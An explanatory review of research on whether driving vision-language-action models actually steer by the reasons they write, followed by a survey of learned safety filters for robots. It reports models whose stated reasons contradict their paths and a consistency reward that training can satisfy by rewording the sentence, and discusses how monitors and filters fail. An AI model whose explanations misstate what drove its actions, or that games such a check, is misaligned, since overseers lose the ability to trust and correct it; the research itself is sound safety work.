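*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) explains that the action expert has access to both the stated reason and everything the backbone has computed about the images, the recorded motion and the text command. A pedestrian can therefore affect the path through the stated reason or directly through the images, and the architecture doesn't determine which route matters more. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each part of the backbone contributes to writing the reason and to producing the path. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 21 or so layers and diverged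 in the later ones, so the two tasks depend on partly different parts of the backbone.

To train its model, NVIDIA collected 700,000 segments of recorded driving and labelled each with a reason for the driver's decision. People wrote roughly a tenth of these reasons, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. Annotators first listed possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, which keeps later events out of the explanation. Then they watched the next six seconds and picked what the driver had done from a fixed list of seven speed and eight steering decisions. The drivers never said why they acted, so the model learns to write what a careful onlooker would write about a human driver. Nothing in this imitation stage checks that the sentence describes the model's own path.

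### What the 37% measures

NVIDIA reports that reasoning improves driving. On difficult recorded scenes, a model that outputs only paths had an error of 0.994 m, measured on the best of six predicted paths. The error was 0.868 m, about 12% lower, for a model that also writes reasons. In 75 simulated scenarios, the rate at which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points, so this is little evidence of an improvement.

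The claimed 37% gain in "reasoning-action consistency" comes from a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates reasons and paths and receives rewards for good ones. A rule computes the consistency reward by converting the path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", extracting the intended behaviour from the stated reason, and comparing the two. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the rule cannot interpret the reason.

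| Training | Quality of the reason (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With an added reward for consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With an added reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The 37% increase is from 0.62 to 0.85. In the second row, training for better reasons alone made the reasons match the path less often, so judging these models by reading their output can be misleading.

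NVIDIA measured the gain on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of the public model. The paper describes no separate consistency metric, so the score apparently uses the same rule that the model was trained to satisfy. More importantly, consistency does not establish causal faithfulness. If the images alone make the car slow down and the sentence merely reports the slowing, the rule still gives a score of 1. It would do so even if a separate program had written the sentence after looking at the path. Training can also raise the score by changing the sentence to match the path, rather than changing the path to match the sentence.

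The 2025 paper includes reinforcement learning in its account of Alpamayo-R1, but the weights that NVIDIA released under that name, and later renamed Alpamayo 1, had only the imitation training, as Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Alpamayo-1.5, which came out in March 2026, did receive reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The 37% gain therefore does not apply to the released Alpamayo-R1 weights. One user, dedarrow, reported in *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment* that the model's stated reason would be to pass a parked car on the left, while its path curved right and caused a collision.

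### A driver that needs no images

Researchers can find out which information a driving model uses by training several versions and withholding different information from each. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, built the DriveMind dataset for this purpose. It covers about 50,000 moments of real driving, each with camera images, a written chain of reasoning, and text giving the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning with access to what the human driver did next.

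They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and tested each version on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios per type. The table shows results at three seconds.

| What the model had | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation data, written reasoning | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and navigation data | 92.60 | 2.55% |
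| Motion and navigation data only | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and written reasoning only | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 36.99. Neither reasoning nor visual input made a useful difference. In most recordings, the human driver continued as before, so the car's later position could be estimated from its current speed and acceleration. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s and slowing by a constant 1 m/s² will travel about 25.5 m in three seconds.

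Comparing separately trained models can show that learning to write reasons didn't improve driving, but not that a model ignores the reasons it writes. To test this, Song and colleagues took the first model in the table, replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it go on to generate the path. This made little difference to the score, which was 92.17. The model could have recovered the right decision from the rest of its reasoning, which was unchanged and included a description of the scene. But replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene made just as little difference, with a score of 92.27.

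These results depend on the test as much as on the models. If seeing a pedestrian doesn't raise a model's score, writing a sentence about the pedestrian is unlikely to raise it. Song and colleagues accept that the high scores partly reflect a weak test, and they are right to find it alarming that a model that can't see the road passes. Written reasons may still help in harder scenes, where NVIDIA found its gain.

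### Reversing the car's history

The mirrored-history test is better evidence because it makes the recorded motion conflict with the reason. Suppose the car has been moving left. The experimenters reverse the sideways part of its recorded positions, so the text input shows it moving right. They leave the images and the car's current speed unchanged. A model that plans from the scene or from its own reasoning should still go left.

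Song and colleagues ran this test on their reasoning model after further reinforcement learning, and on OmniDrive, an existing driving model. Both models consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre. In every sample the researchers inspected from the reasoning model, the written reasoning contradicted the planned path. The model would correctly argue from the images for turning left, then produce a path to the right.

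In these cases the written reason misstated what determined the direction. A real car's recorded positions would rarely contradict its cameras, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would turn the wrong way in traffic. It does show that on an ordinary left turn, where the positions and cameras agree, a correct written reason is no evidence that the model turned left for that reason.

A second test added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 m on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would carry the car. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model without this training, also overreacted, but only by a factor of 1.35. Some reaction is reasonable because a car should normally trust its speed sensor, but a planner that used the road in the images would have reason to correct the error instead of amplifying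 it.

Song and colleagues call the reasoning a by-product, but their attention measurements support a slightly weaker conclusion. Attention determines how much a network draws on each earlier token. While the model generated its path, about 19% of the final layer's attention went to the reasoning, 27% to the motion and navigation data, and under 2% to the images. Attention is a poor measure of influence, but a 19% share doesn't suggest that the path is entirely disconnected from the reasoning.

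### Editing the reasons of finished models

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, edited the reasons given by Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, without changing the models themselves. Researchers used the same kind of test on the Sokoban agent's internal plan, but there they needed a probe to find what to edit.

For each scene, they let the model write its reason and produce a path. Then they replaced the reason, kept everything else the same, and measured the average distance between the new path and the original one. They used five edits:

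- deleting the reason
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- inserting a decision from another scene
- negating the decision with a fixed template
- having a language model rewrite it as a different decision, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left"

Any change of wording might disturb a network a little. To allow for this, they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

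effect of an edit = distance moved after the edit − distance moved after a paraphrase.

Finally, they blanked the cameras and measured the effect of rewriting a decision as a share of the resulting change in the path. For example, if rewriting a decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect is the difference, 0.6 m. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 m, the effect is 20% of the camera effect. The table gives their average results on this scale. DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 scenes) are sets of recorded driving.

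| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Negated | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |

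AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its content mattered much less. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This fits ORION's design, in which the planner receives a summary vector from the language model instead of the written words. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewritten decisions but hardly to the other two changes in meaning. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three.

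Even in Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect was a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. The path moved by an average of 0.64 m, and its end by 2.09 m. Two metres is a lot if the edit changes which side of a truck the car should pass on, but very little if it changes driving on to stopping. A car that keeps going at 10 m/s covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds, whereas one that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 12.5 m. The averages mix both kinds of edit. They also don't show whether the path moved towards the new decision, a weakness that the Sokoban experiments avoided.

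### Stated directions and removed objects

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with unedited paths. In scenes where a model's reason mentioned going left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-R1's path matched in 59 of 121 scenes (49%) and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155 (46%), no better than chance.

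So the model whose path responded most to the meaning of its reasons was also the least likely to drive as they indicated. AutoVLA usually did what it said, but its path hardly changed when the stated decision did. A common cause of both the words and the path would easily explain AutoVLA's result, and the driving instruction in its input may well be that cause.

The path's endpoint is a poor measure of whether the Alpamayo models' steering matches their statements. NVIDIA's list of steering decisions includes the "nudge", a temporary shift to one side to give an obstacle more room. A car that correctly moves half a metre left around a truck and then returns to the middle of its lane can end a few centimetres to the right of where it started, and the test would count this as a contradiction. The typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only 0.01 m in Alpamayo-1.5, as we would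 expect if many of the statements were about nudges. Comparing the stated direction with the path's furthest sideways movement would be fairer. Some contradictions are surely real, as dedarrow's collisions suggest, but 46% probably understates how often the model's steering matches its statements.

In the last KAIST experiment, the researchers edited the scene instead of the stated reason. They identified the object that each reason cited, such as a stopped truck, and used an image-editing model to remove it from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections. Human raters gave the chosen editing model an average of 4.61 out of 5 for realism and clean removal. The driving model then generated a new reason and a new path. The experiment covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

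In every case the researchers evaluated, the new reason no longer cited the removed object. This is encouraging because it means the sentences describe what the cameras show and are not stock phrases. However, the paths did not always change to match the new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a truck on the left. Without the truck, the stated plan was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such cases but do not report how common they are.

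### Questions about causes

A model might also write poor reasons because it doesn't know which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge with 7,285 questions about 850 recorded scenes. It sorts the objects in each scene into three groups. A green light at a junction is *active* because it is why the car is proceeding. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is *dormant* because the car would act differently if they stepped out. A parked car off to the side is a *distractor*. A language model drafted these labels, and human reviewers corrected at least one label in 46% of the scene samples.

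Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that NVIDIA used as the backbone of Alpamayo-1.5, did best of the 13 models. It answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, which is below chance partly because the benchmark marks an answer wrong if its software can't interpret the format. But Alpamayo-1.5 also seems to have lost much of its ability to answer such questions when it was trained to drive.

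Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan under a changed premise, for example if the light were red, and compared the resulting paths with 1,000 reference paths. Alpamayo-1.5's average error over three seconds was 1.31 m in the real scenes and 2.70 m on the 209 reference paths that project forward from a changed scene. On the other 791, which cover what the car would have done in the previous two seconds, it was 1.70 m. Across the 13 models, the correlation between question-answering accuracy and error on the original path was −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and motor planning are "statistically decoupled".

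Thirteen models are too few to support that conclusion, because a measured correlation of −0.1 in a sample that small is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares different models, whereas the question for an explanation is whether one model's path depends on its own stated reason. A model's causal knowledge may not determine whether it does.

They did test that dependence in a single scene, by giving models reasons that called for incompatible behaviour, and Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change at all. This is consistent with the KAIST result, which is an average over 349 scenes and could include many where the reason has no effect. A single demonstration could therefore be misleading in either direction.

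### When the words and the images agree

Changing a model's stated reason can have little effect on its driving even when the reason does influence it. Suppose a network brakes if its sentence is "stop" or if its images show a pedestrian in the road. If an experimenter changes the sentence from "stop" to "proceed" while the pedestrian is still in the images, the car brakes anyway. The test shows no effect, although "stop" alone would have made the car brake. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause *overdetermined*. To detect the sentence's influence, the experimenter has to hide the pedestrian and then compare "stop" with "proceed".

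Some of the evidence fits this account. Deleting the reason changed Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, while a false reason changed the path considerably, as we would expect if a true reason only repeats what the images already provide. Chembu and colleagues both edited the reasons and hid some of the inputs, in a single scene. The edited reasons did not affect the path of a model called OpenREAD whenever it had images, which is consistent with overdetermination. But they did not affect Alpamayo-1.5's path whichever inputs were hidden, so in that scene the images can't have been masking the influence of the words.

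Overdetermination also raises the question of what makes a sentence a good explanation. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" cites the pedestrian as the cause of the stop. If the car would have driven on without the pedestrian, the explanation names a real cause, even if the network would have stopped without writing anything. Removing the pedestrian from the scene can test this, but editing the text can't, and accident investigators should care most about the test that removes the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues had several hundred edited scenes but unfortunately did not report how much each model's path changed when the cited object disappeared. DriveMind's models did badly even by this more lenient standard, because the path followed the recorded motion when it disagreed with the images.

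A supervisor can control the car through its stated reasons only if changing the words changes what the car does. Suppose a monitoring program reads "proceed, the crossing is clear", detects a pedestrian, and replaces the sentence with "stop". The words now disagree with the model's reading of the images, and given the KAIST figures, nobody should rely on the correction working in that case.

Another objection is that edited reasons are unusual input. During training, the reason nearly always fits the scene, so the network has had little chance to learn what to do when it doesn't. The paraphrase control addresses odd wording but not this mismatch. The filler was a string of full stops, unlike any reason a model would write, so AutoVLA's large response to it may reflect disruption rather than dependence on the reason. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the small effects of false decisions,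 because unfamiliar input would be at least as likely to disrupt the path as to leave it unchanged. Decisions from other scenes are also sentences the model might have written itself.

All these tests also use recorded driving. Manalu and colleagues, and Chembu and colleagues, compare single predicted paths. Song and colleagues let the car move, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what it does. On a real road, a shift of 0.64 m would change the next images, and the model would then write a new reason. The shift might grow, or the model might correct it within a second. NVIDIA's simulated scenarios replay the other traffic too. Their results suggest that a model trained to write reasons stays on the road more often, but the benefit could come from what the model learned in training, even if the written reason didn't cause any particular steering action.

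### Training the sentence and the path to agree

NVIDIA's consistency reward is the only training method in these studies that measurably improved the match between a model's stated reasons and its driving. As measured by the rule, it cut the share of mismatched or uninterpretable reasons from 38% to 15%. DriveMind's reinforcement learning had no such reward. It rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the right output format, and the resulting model still contradicted its own reasoning in the mirrored-history test. So reinforcement learning by itself doesn't make a model drive according to its stated reasons, and the choice of reward matters.

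The KAIST results come closest to testing whether the link is also causal. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded more to every change of meaning than Alpamayo-R1, which was not. Manalu and colleagues treat the two models as differing only in this last stage of training. But NVIDIA lists other changes in Alpamayo-1.5, including the newer Cosmos-Reason2 backbone and support for navigation guidance, so some of the difference may come from those.

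Agreement learned through the reward may not fully carry over to the car. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, reinforcement learning works on path tokens that the backbone writes, but in the car a separate action expert produces the path. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewards tying a model's reasoning to familiar paths damage its knowledge of causes, since the model that lost least from driving training was rewarded for correct answers regardless of the path. They compared only four pairs of models, which also differed in other ways, so this is just a plausible guess.

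NVIDIA has since introduced Alpamayo 2 Super and a program for reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation (*Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*). Such training lets a model learn from the results of its own steering, but a reward for safe driving alone would not require the path to depend on the stated reason. To test whether a consistency reward creates that dependence, researchers could train one model twice, with and without the reward, then edit the reasons each version gives and compare how much their paths change.

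## Safety filters that run on a robot's learned model

If a car's stated reasons have little effect on its steering, engineers cannot make the car safe by checking those reasons, but they can guard against unsafe behaviour directly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and the aircraft went into a dive. Without needing any information about the cause of the dive, an automatic system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

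Auto GCAS is a safety filter. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a filter is generally easier to verify than the controller it guards, because it doesn't have to do the task well. Engineers can also change the controller, or let a person take over, without verifying the filter again, whereas SPOWL's cost limit restricts the search of one planner. But a filter relies on a model of the machine, and its guarantees no longer hold when the machine deviates significantly from that model. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), filters also need up-to-date measurements, a corrective action the machine can still carry out, and a fallback for when the computation fails.

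### When it is too late to brake

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can look harmless now and still make a later failure unavoidable. *Reachability analysis* works out the states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

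Suppose a robot is moving towards a line it must not cross. At the start of each second, it can lower its speed by 1 m/s, keep it, or raise it by 1 m/s, and it travels at the new speed for that second. It cannot reverse. Its margin ℓ is its distance to the line, which becomes negative once the robot has crossed.

At 3 m/s, the robot needs 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 m to stop. If it is 5 m from the line and brakes as hard as it can, it stops with 2 m to spare. The value V of this state is 2, the smallest margin the robot will have if it takes the best actions from now on. If it instead keeps its speed for one second, it will have a margin of 2 m to the line but still be moving at 3 m/s. V is then 2 − 3 = −1, because even full braking would take it 1 m over the line.

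The general rule is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The value of a state is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the best value the robot can reach next. MuZero and TD-MPC2 use value functions that add up rewards, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. Here, 99 safe steps and one collision get the value of the collision.

A filter can now check the robot's proposal to keep its speed. The next state would have a value of −1, so the filter replaces the proposal with braking.

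### From distances to images

There is no formula for how close an open bag of Skittles is to spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore run the same analysis on the latent states of a learned model. Their *latent safety filter* works like this:

1. A world model learns to predict the next latent state from recorded images and actions. For the Skittles task they made 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag safely and 150 of spills.
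2. People label the images that show a spill. A classifier ℓ learns to give these a negative score and all others a positive one.
3. Reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts trains the value V and a safety policy, which picks the action leading to the highest V.
4. When a person or a policy proposes an action, the model predicts the next latent state z′. If V(z′) is above a small margin ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the safety policy's action.

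The equation for V becomes

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }.

With γ = 1 and a single possible next state, this is the braking robot's equation. Setting γ slightly lower mixes in some of the current margin, so repeated updates settle on one answer. E averages over the next states that are possible under the model, so it can hide a rare disaster. An action that leads to a value of 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise averages 0.8, which easily passes the margin of 0.3 that Nakamura and colleagues used on the real robot.

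The first test of the filter used a simulated car, for which the truly safe states could be calculated. The safety policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid it. A version that received the car's exact position and heading avoided it from 246. In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recording, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%.

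On a real Franka arm, a common research robot, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy by demonstrating unsafe lifts with the bag sealed. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. Other researchers have since tried the method on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026).

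Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurances, because the model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. Part of the original case for filters was that the filter is simpler than the complicated controller it guards, as in Auto GCAS. A latent safety filter gives up that advantage because it uses one set of neural networks to guard another.

### What an operator learns from an intervention

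Nakamura and colleagues also had a person steer the arm with the filter running. The filter let the person lift the bag by its open end, but blocked the movement when they grasped the closed end and pulled up sharply.

The filter refused the action only because V at the predicted next state was not above the margin. This explanation is causally faithful, because raising V above the margin would have let the action through. But it doesn't explain why a policy proposed the action, and it gives little information about the danger, since V doesn't measure how many steps away the spill is.

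Operators at least need to know that the filter has changed their command, or they may blame themselves or the robot. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a headset shows whether the robot is paused, following the command unchanged, or following a filtered one. The filter changed 8.45% of commands in one configuration and 26.78% in another. The size of the change matters too. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for AI-assisted motor racing that alters the driver's action as little as possible. Nakamura and colleagues' filter instead switches to the action with the highest V, which may have little to do with what the operator wanted.

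Once the filter has intervened, nobody can observe whether the bag would have spilled. The best available test is to replay actions that are known to have ended badly, with the filter on. Nakamura and colleagues did this with new bags. Their filter had learned from red Skittles bags, and it also prevented spills from green and purple ones, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags.

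### A car that jumps to safety

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a learned model can fail in unfamiliar situations. A simulated car had to stay out of two regions, and the training data had no examples of it inside one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place like those in the training data. A filter that learns from such predictions will rate driving into the region as safe.

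Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model on recordings in which the car never turned right, their filter rated states as unsafe if turning right was the only way to avoid a collision.

Inspecting the predicted state would not expose the jump, because the car ends up somewhere perfectly ordinary. Seo and colleagues instead ask how well the recordings cover the *transition*, meaning the step from one state and action to the next. Their system, UNISafe, adds the following to a latent safety filter:

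1. Several extra networks (ten for the car, five for the robot arm) learn to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. They start from different random weights, and each outputs a best guess and a spread around it.
2. UNISafe measures how much the networks disagree, and calls the result u. Networks with plenty of data about a transition should agree, while networks without it should guess differently.
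3. If u is above a threshold θ, the transition counts as unfamiliar.
4. Unfamiliar transitions count as failures. The margin becomes min{ ℓ(z), κ(θ − u) }, where κ is a positive constant, so it is negative whenever u exceeds θ.
5. V and the safety policy learn from this new margin. The robot therefore also avoids states from which it could not help entering unfamiliar ones.

The measure in step 2 is

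u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is an entropy, a number that grows as a prediction becomes more spread out. Subtracting the second term removes ordinary randomness, which more data would not reduce. Suppose that two networks predict positions 2 m apart. If each has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 m, u is 0.38. If each has a spread of 10 m, u is only 0.005, because the gap is tiny compared with the randomness that both networks expect.

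### Setting the threshold

UNISafe sets θ by *conformal prediction*, which turns a ranking of past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose that the researchers hold back nine recordings from training. They give each recording a score, which is the level that u stays below in 95% of its steps. In order, the scores are

0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.40.

The researchers accept that one familiar recording in five may exceed the threshold. They set θ to the score with rank (1 − 0.2) × (9 + 1) = 8, rounding up if necessary, so θ = 0.26. A tenth recording from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 0.26 only if it comes ninth or tenth, a 20% probability. This argument works for any distribution of scores, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new recording must be as likely as any other to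 take each place.

For the real robot, Seo and colleagues set the threshold at the 28th-lowest score from 30 recordings. This guarantees a probability of at least 90% that a new recording of the familiar kind will have at least 90% of its steps below the threshold.

This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that UNISafe will detect unfamiliar ones. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy the limit on false alarms because it would never raise an alarm at all. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only this component, not the whole filter.

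Evidence that the filter prevents failures therefore has to come from experiments. In one simulation, an arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results for 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
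| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe prevented more failures than the ordinary latent filter but replaced about five times as many actions. With a different policy, trained by imitation, 51% of attempts failed with the ordinary latent filter, compared with 44% with no filter. UNISafe reduced failures to 15% but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also had a Franka arm play Jenga, where the aim is to remove a block without collapsing the tower. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. It fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. But every sequence had originally ended in collapse, so an arm that refused to move would have scored 0%. Seo and colleagues report that the filter let careful moves through when a person controlled the arm, but they give no figures.

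UNISafe's benefit depends on what is missing from the data. For the simulated car, the data combined 1,000 careful recordings with a varying number of random ones. With 50 random recordings, UNISafe distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, compared with 84% for the ordinary filter. With 500, both reached 97%.

UNISafe checks u and V separately, so a display could also show whether it intervened because it predicted a failure or because the situation was unfamiliar. The distinction isn't perfect, because an unfamiliar state several steps ahead can also lower V. If even the safety policy's action leads to an unfamiliar transition, an extended version halts the robot so that a person can step in.

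### When the networks agree and are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's networks had not been trained on the zone, but their predictions still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal base their filter's caution on errors it has actually observed. After each action, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the encoding of what the camera then showed. It uses these errors to judge the next action:

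1. It chooses a radius q that would have covered most of the errors so far.
2. It searches the latent states within q of the next predicted state for the one with the lowest V.
3. It lets the proposed action through only if this lowest V is above the margin.

In the slippery zone the errors rise, so the radius grows and the lowest V falls. The filter intervenes earlier, and the car avoids the obstacle.

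The radius follows a rule called *adaptive conformal inference*. Suppose that the designers accept an error larger than q in 20% of steps. The filter keeps a number α, which starts at 0.2, and sets q so that a share 1 − α of past errors lies below it. After each step it updates

α ← α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the error was larger than q and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α by 0.04, which makes the next radius larger. A step without a miss raises α by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four other steps, and in the long run about one step in five is a miss. This works even if conditions change along the way.

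In Cao and Bansal's filter, however, the radius also has an upper limit, which keeps the search from wandering into meaningless latent states. They set it from calibration recordings, as UNISafe sets its threshold, and this weakens the guarantee. With the settings they used on a real robot, the share of misses in a run of T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T,

with a probability of at least 75%. A run of 100 steps lasts about seven seconds, and for such a run the limit is 62%. The errors could thus exceed the radius in most steps without violating the theorem. The filter may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not establish that.

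The theorem is also limited to prediction errors and does not cover accidents. It assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may no longer hold once the filter intervenes and the robot makes recovery movements that the recordings lack. V still comes from the faulty model, so the filter can misjudge how bad a state is even though it looks for the worst one nearby.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. A Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed anywhere else. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with four filters, 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out, UNISafe and the new filter still worked well, but the other two mostly failed. When the model received camera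 images ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others.

Cao and Bansal also trained a decoder to draw the state that their search had found. In a simulation, the arm was carrying a globe past a vase. When the filter intervened, the picture showed the vase toppling over, which was the failure the filter was meant to prevent.

This is the most informative explanation any of these filters offers. The filter acted on the value of the state shown in the picture, whereas Dreamer's pictures play no part in its actions. However, the search looks for the worst case, and Cao and Bansal point out that the states it considers may not be physically possible. An operator should therefore read the picture as a state the filter could not rule out, given its recent errors, rather than as a forecast.

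### Safe actions that the filter refuses

A filter can prevent every failure by refusing every action, so a low failure rate alone does not show that it works well. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because its latent state lacks information. If an encoder gives two situations the same latent state, the filter must either allow an action in both or refuse it in both, even when the action is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

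Two recorded latent states are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into *cells*. Suppose there are three cells. The first contains 50 safe actions, the second 30 safe actions and one dangerous one, and the third 20 safe actions and 15 dangerous ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell and allows nothing dangerous has to refuse the second and third cells, and with them 50 of the 100 safe actions. Mootz and colleagues call this share the *overlap*, and the same reasoning proves that no filter of this kind can refuse a smaller share of the safe actions.

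In their experiment, a planner steers a ball through a simulated maze containing a randomly placed block that appears only in the camera image. They compared three sources for the filter's latent state and set each filter to allow about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block dangers allowed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
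| A world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, the two contact rates fell to 6% and 1%.

Mootz and colleagues then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. In every pair, the filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes. The block was in the images, but the encoder had dropped it, the kind of information loss that Wang and colleagues warn about.

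However, the separate encoder makes the planner harder to explain. An engineer who decodes the planner's rollouts will not see the block, even though the filter refused the action because of it.

The overlap is useful for comparing encoders, but its absolute size means little because it depends on the size of the cells. If every cell held a single action, the overlap would be zero. The filters in the table can also distinguish between actions within a cell, which is why the first one refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The separate encoder's advantage also disappeared when the filters could let through 20% of dangerous actions.

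### How far a 2% limit reaches

Mootz and colleagues also set their threshold by conformal prediction, but they ranked dangerous actions instead of familiar recordings. The classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter blocks actions that score at or above the threshold. They took one dangerous action from each of 598 calibration episodes and placed the threshold at the 11th-lowest score, so a new dangerous action has at most a 2% chance of passing the filter. This guarantee is more useful than UNISafe's because it limits missed dangers. They also prove that if the fallback, here braking, always keeps the ball safe, a single step has at most a 2% chance of taking the ball from a safe state to one where braking cannot save it.

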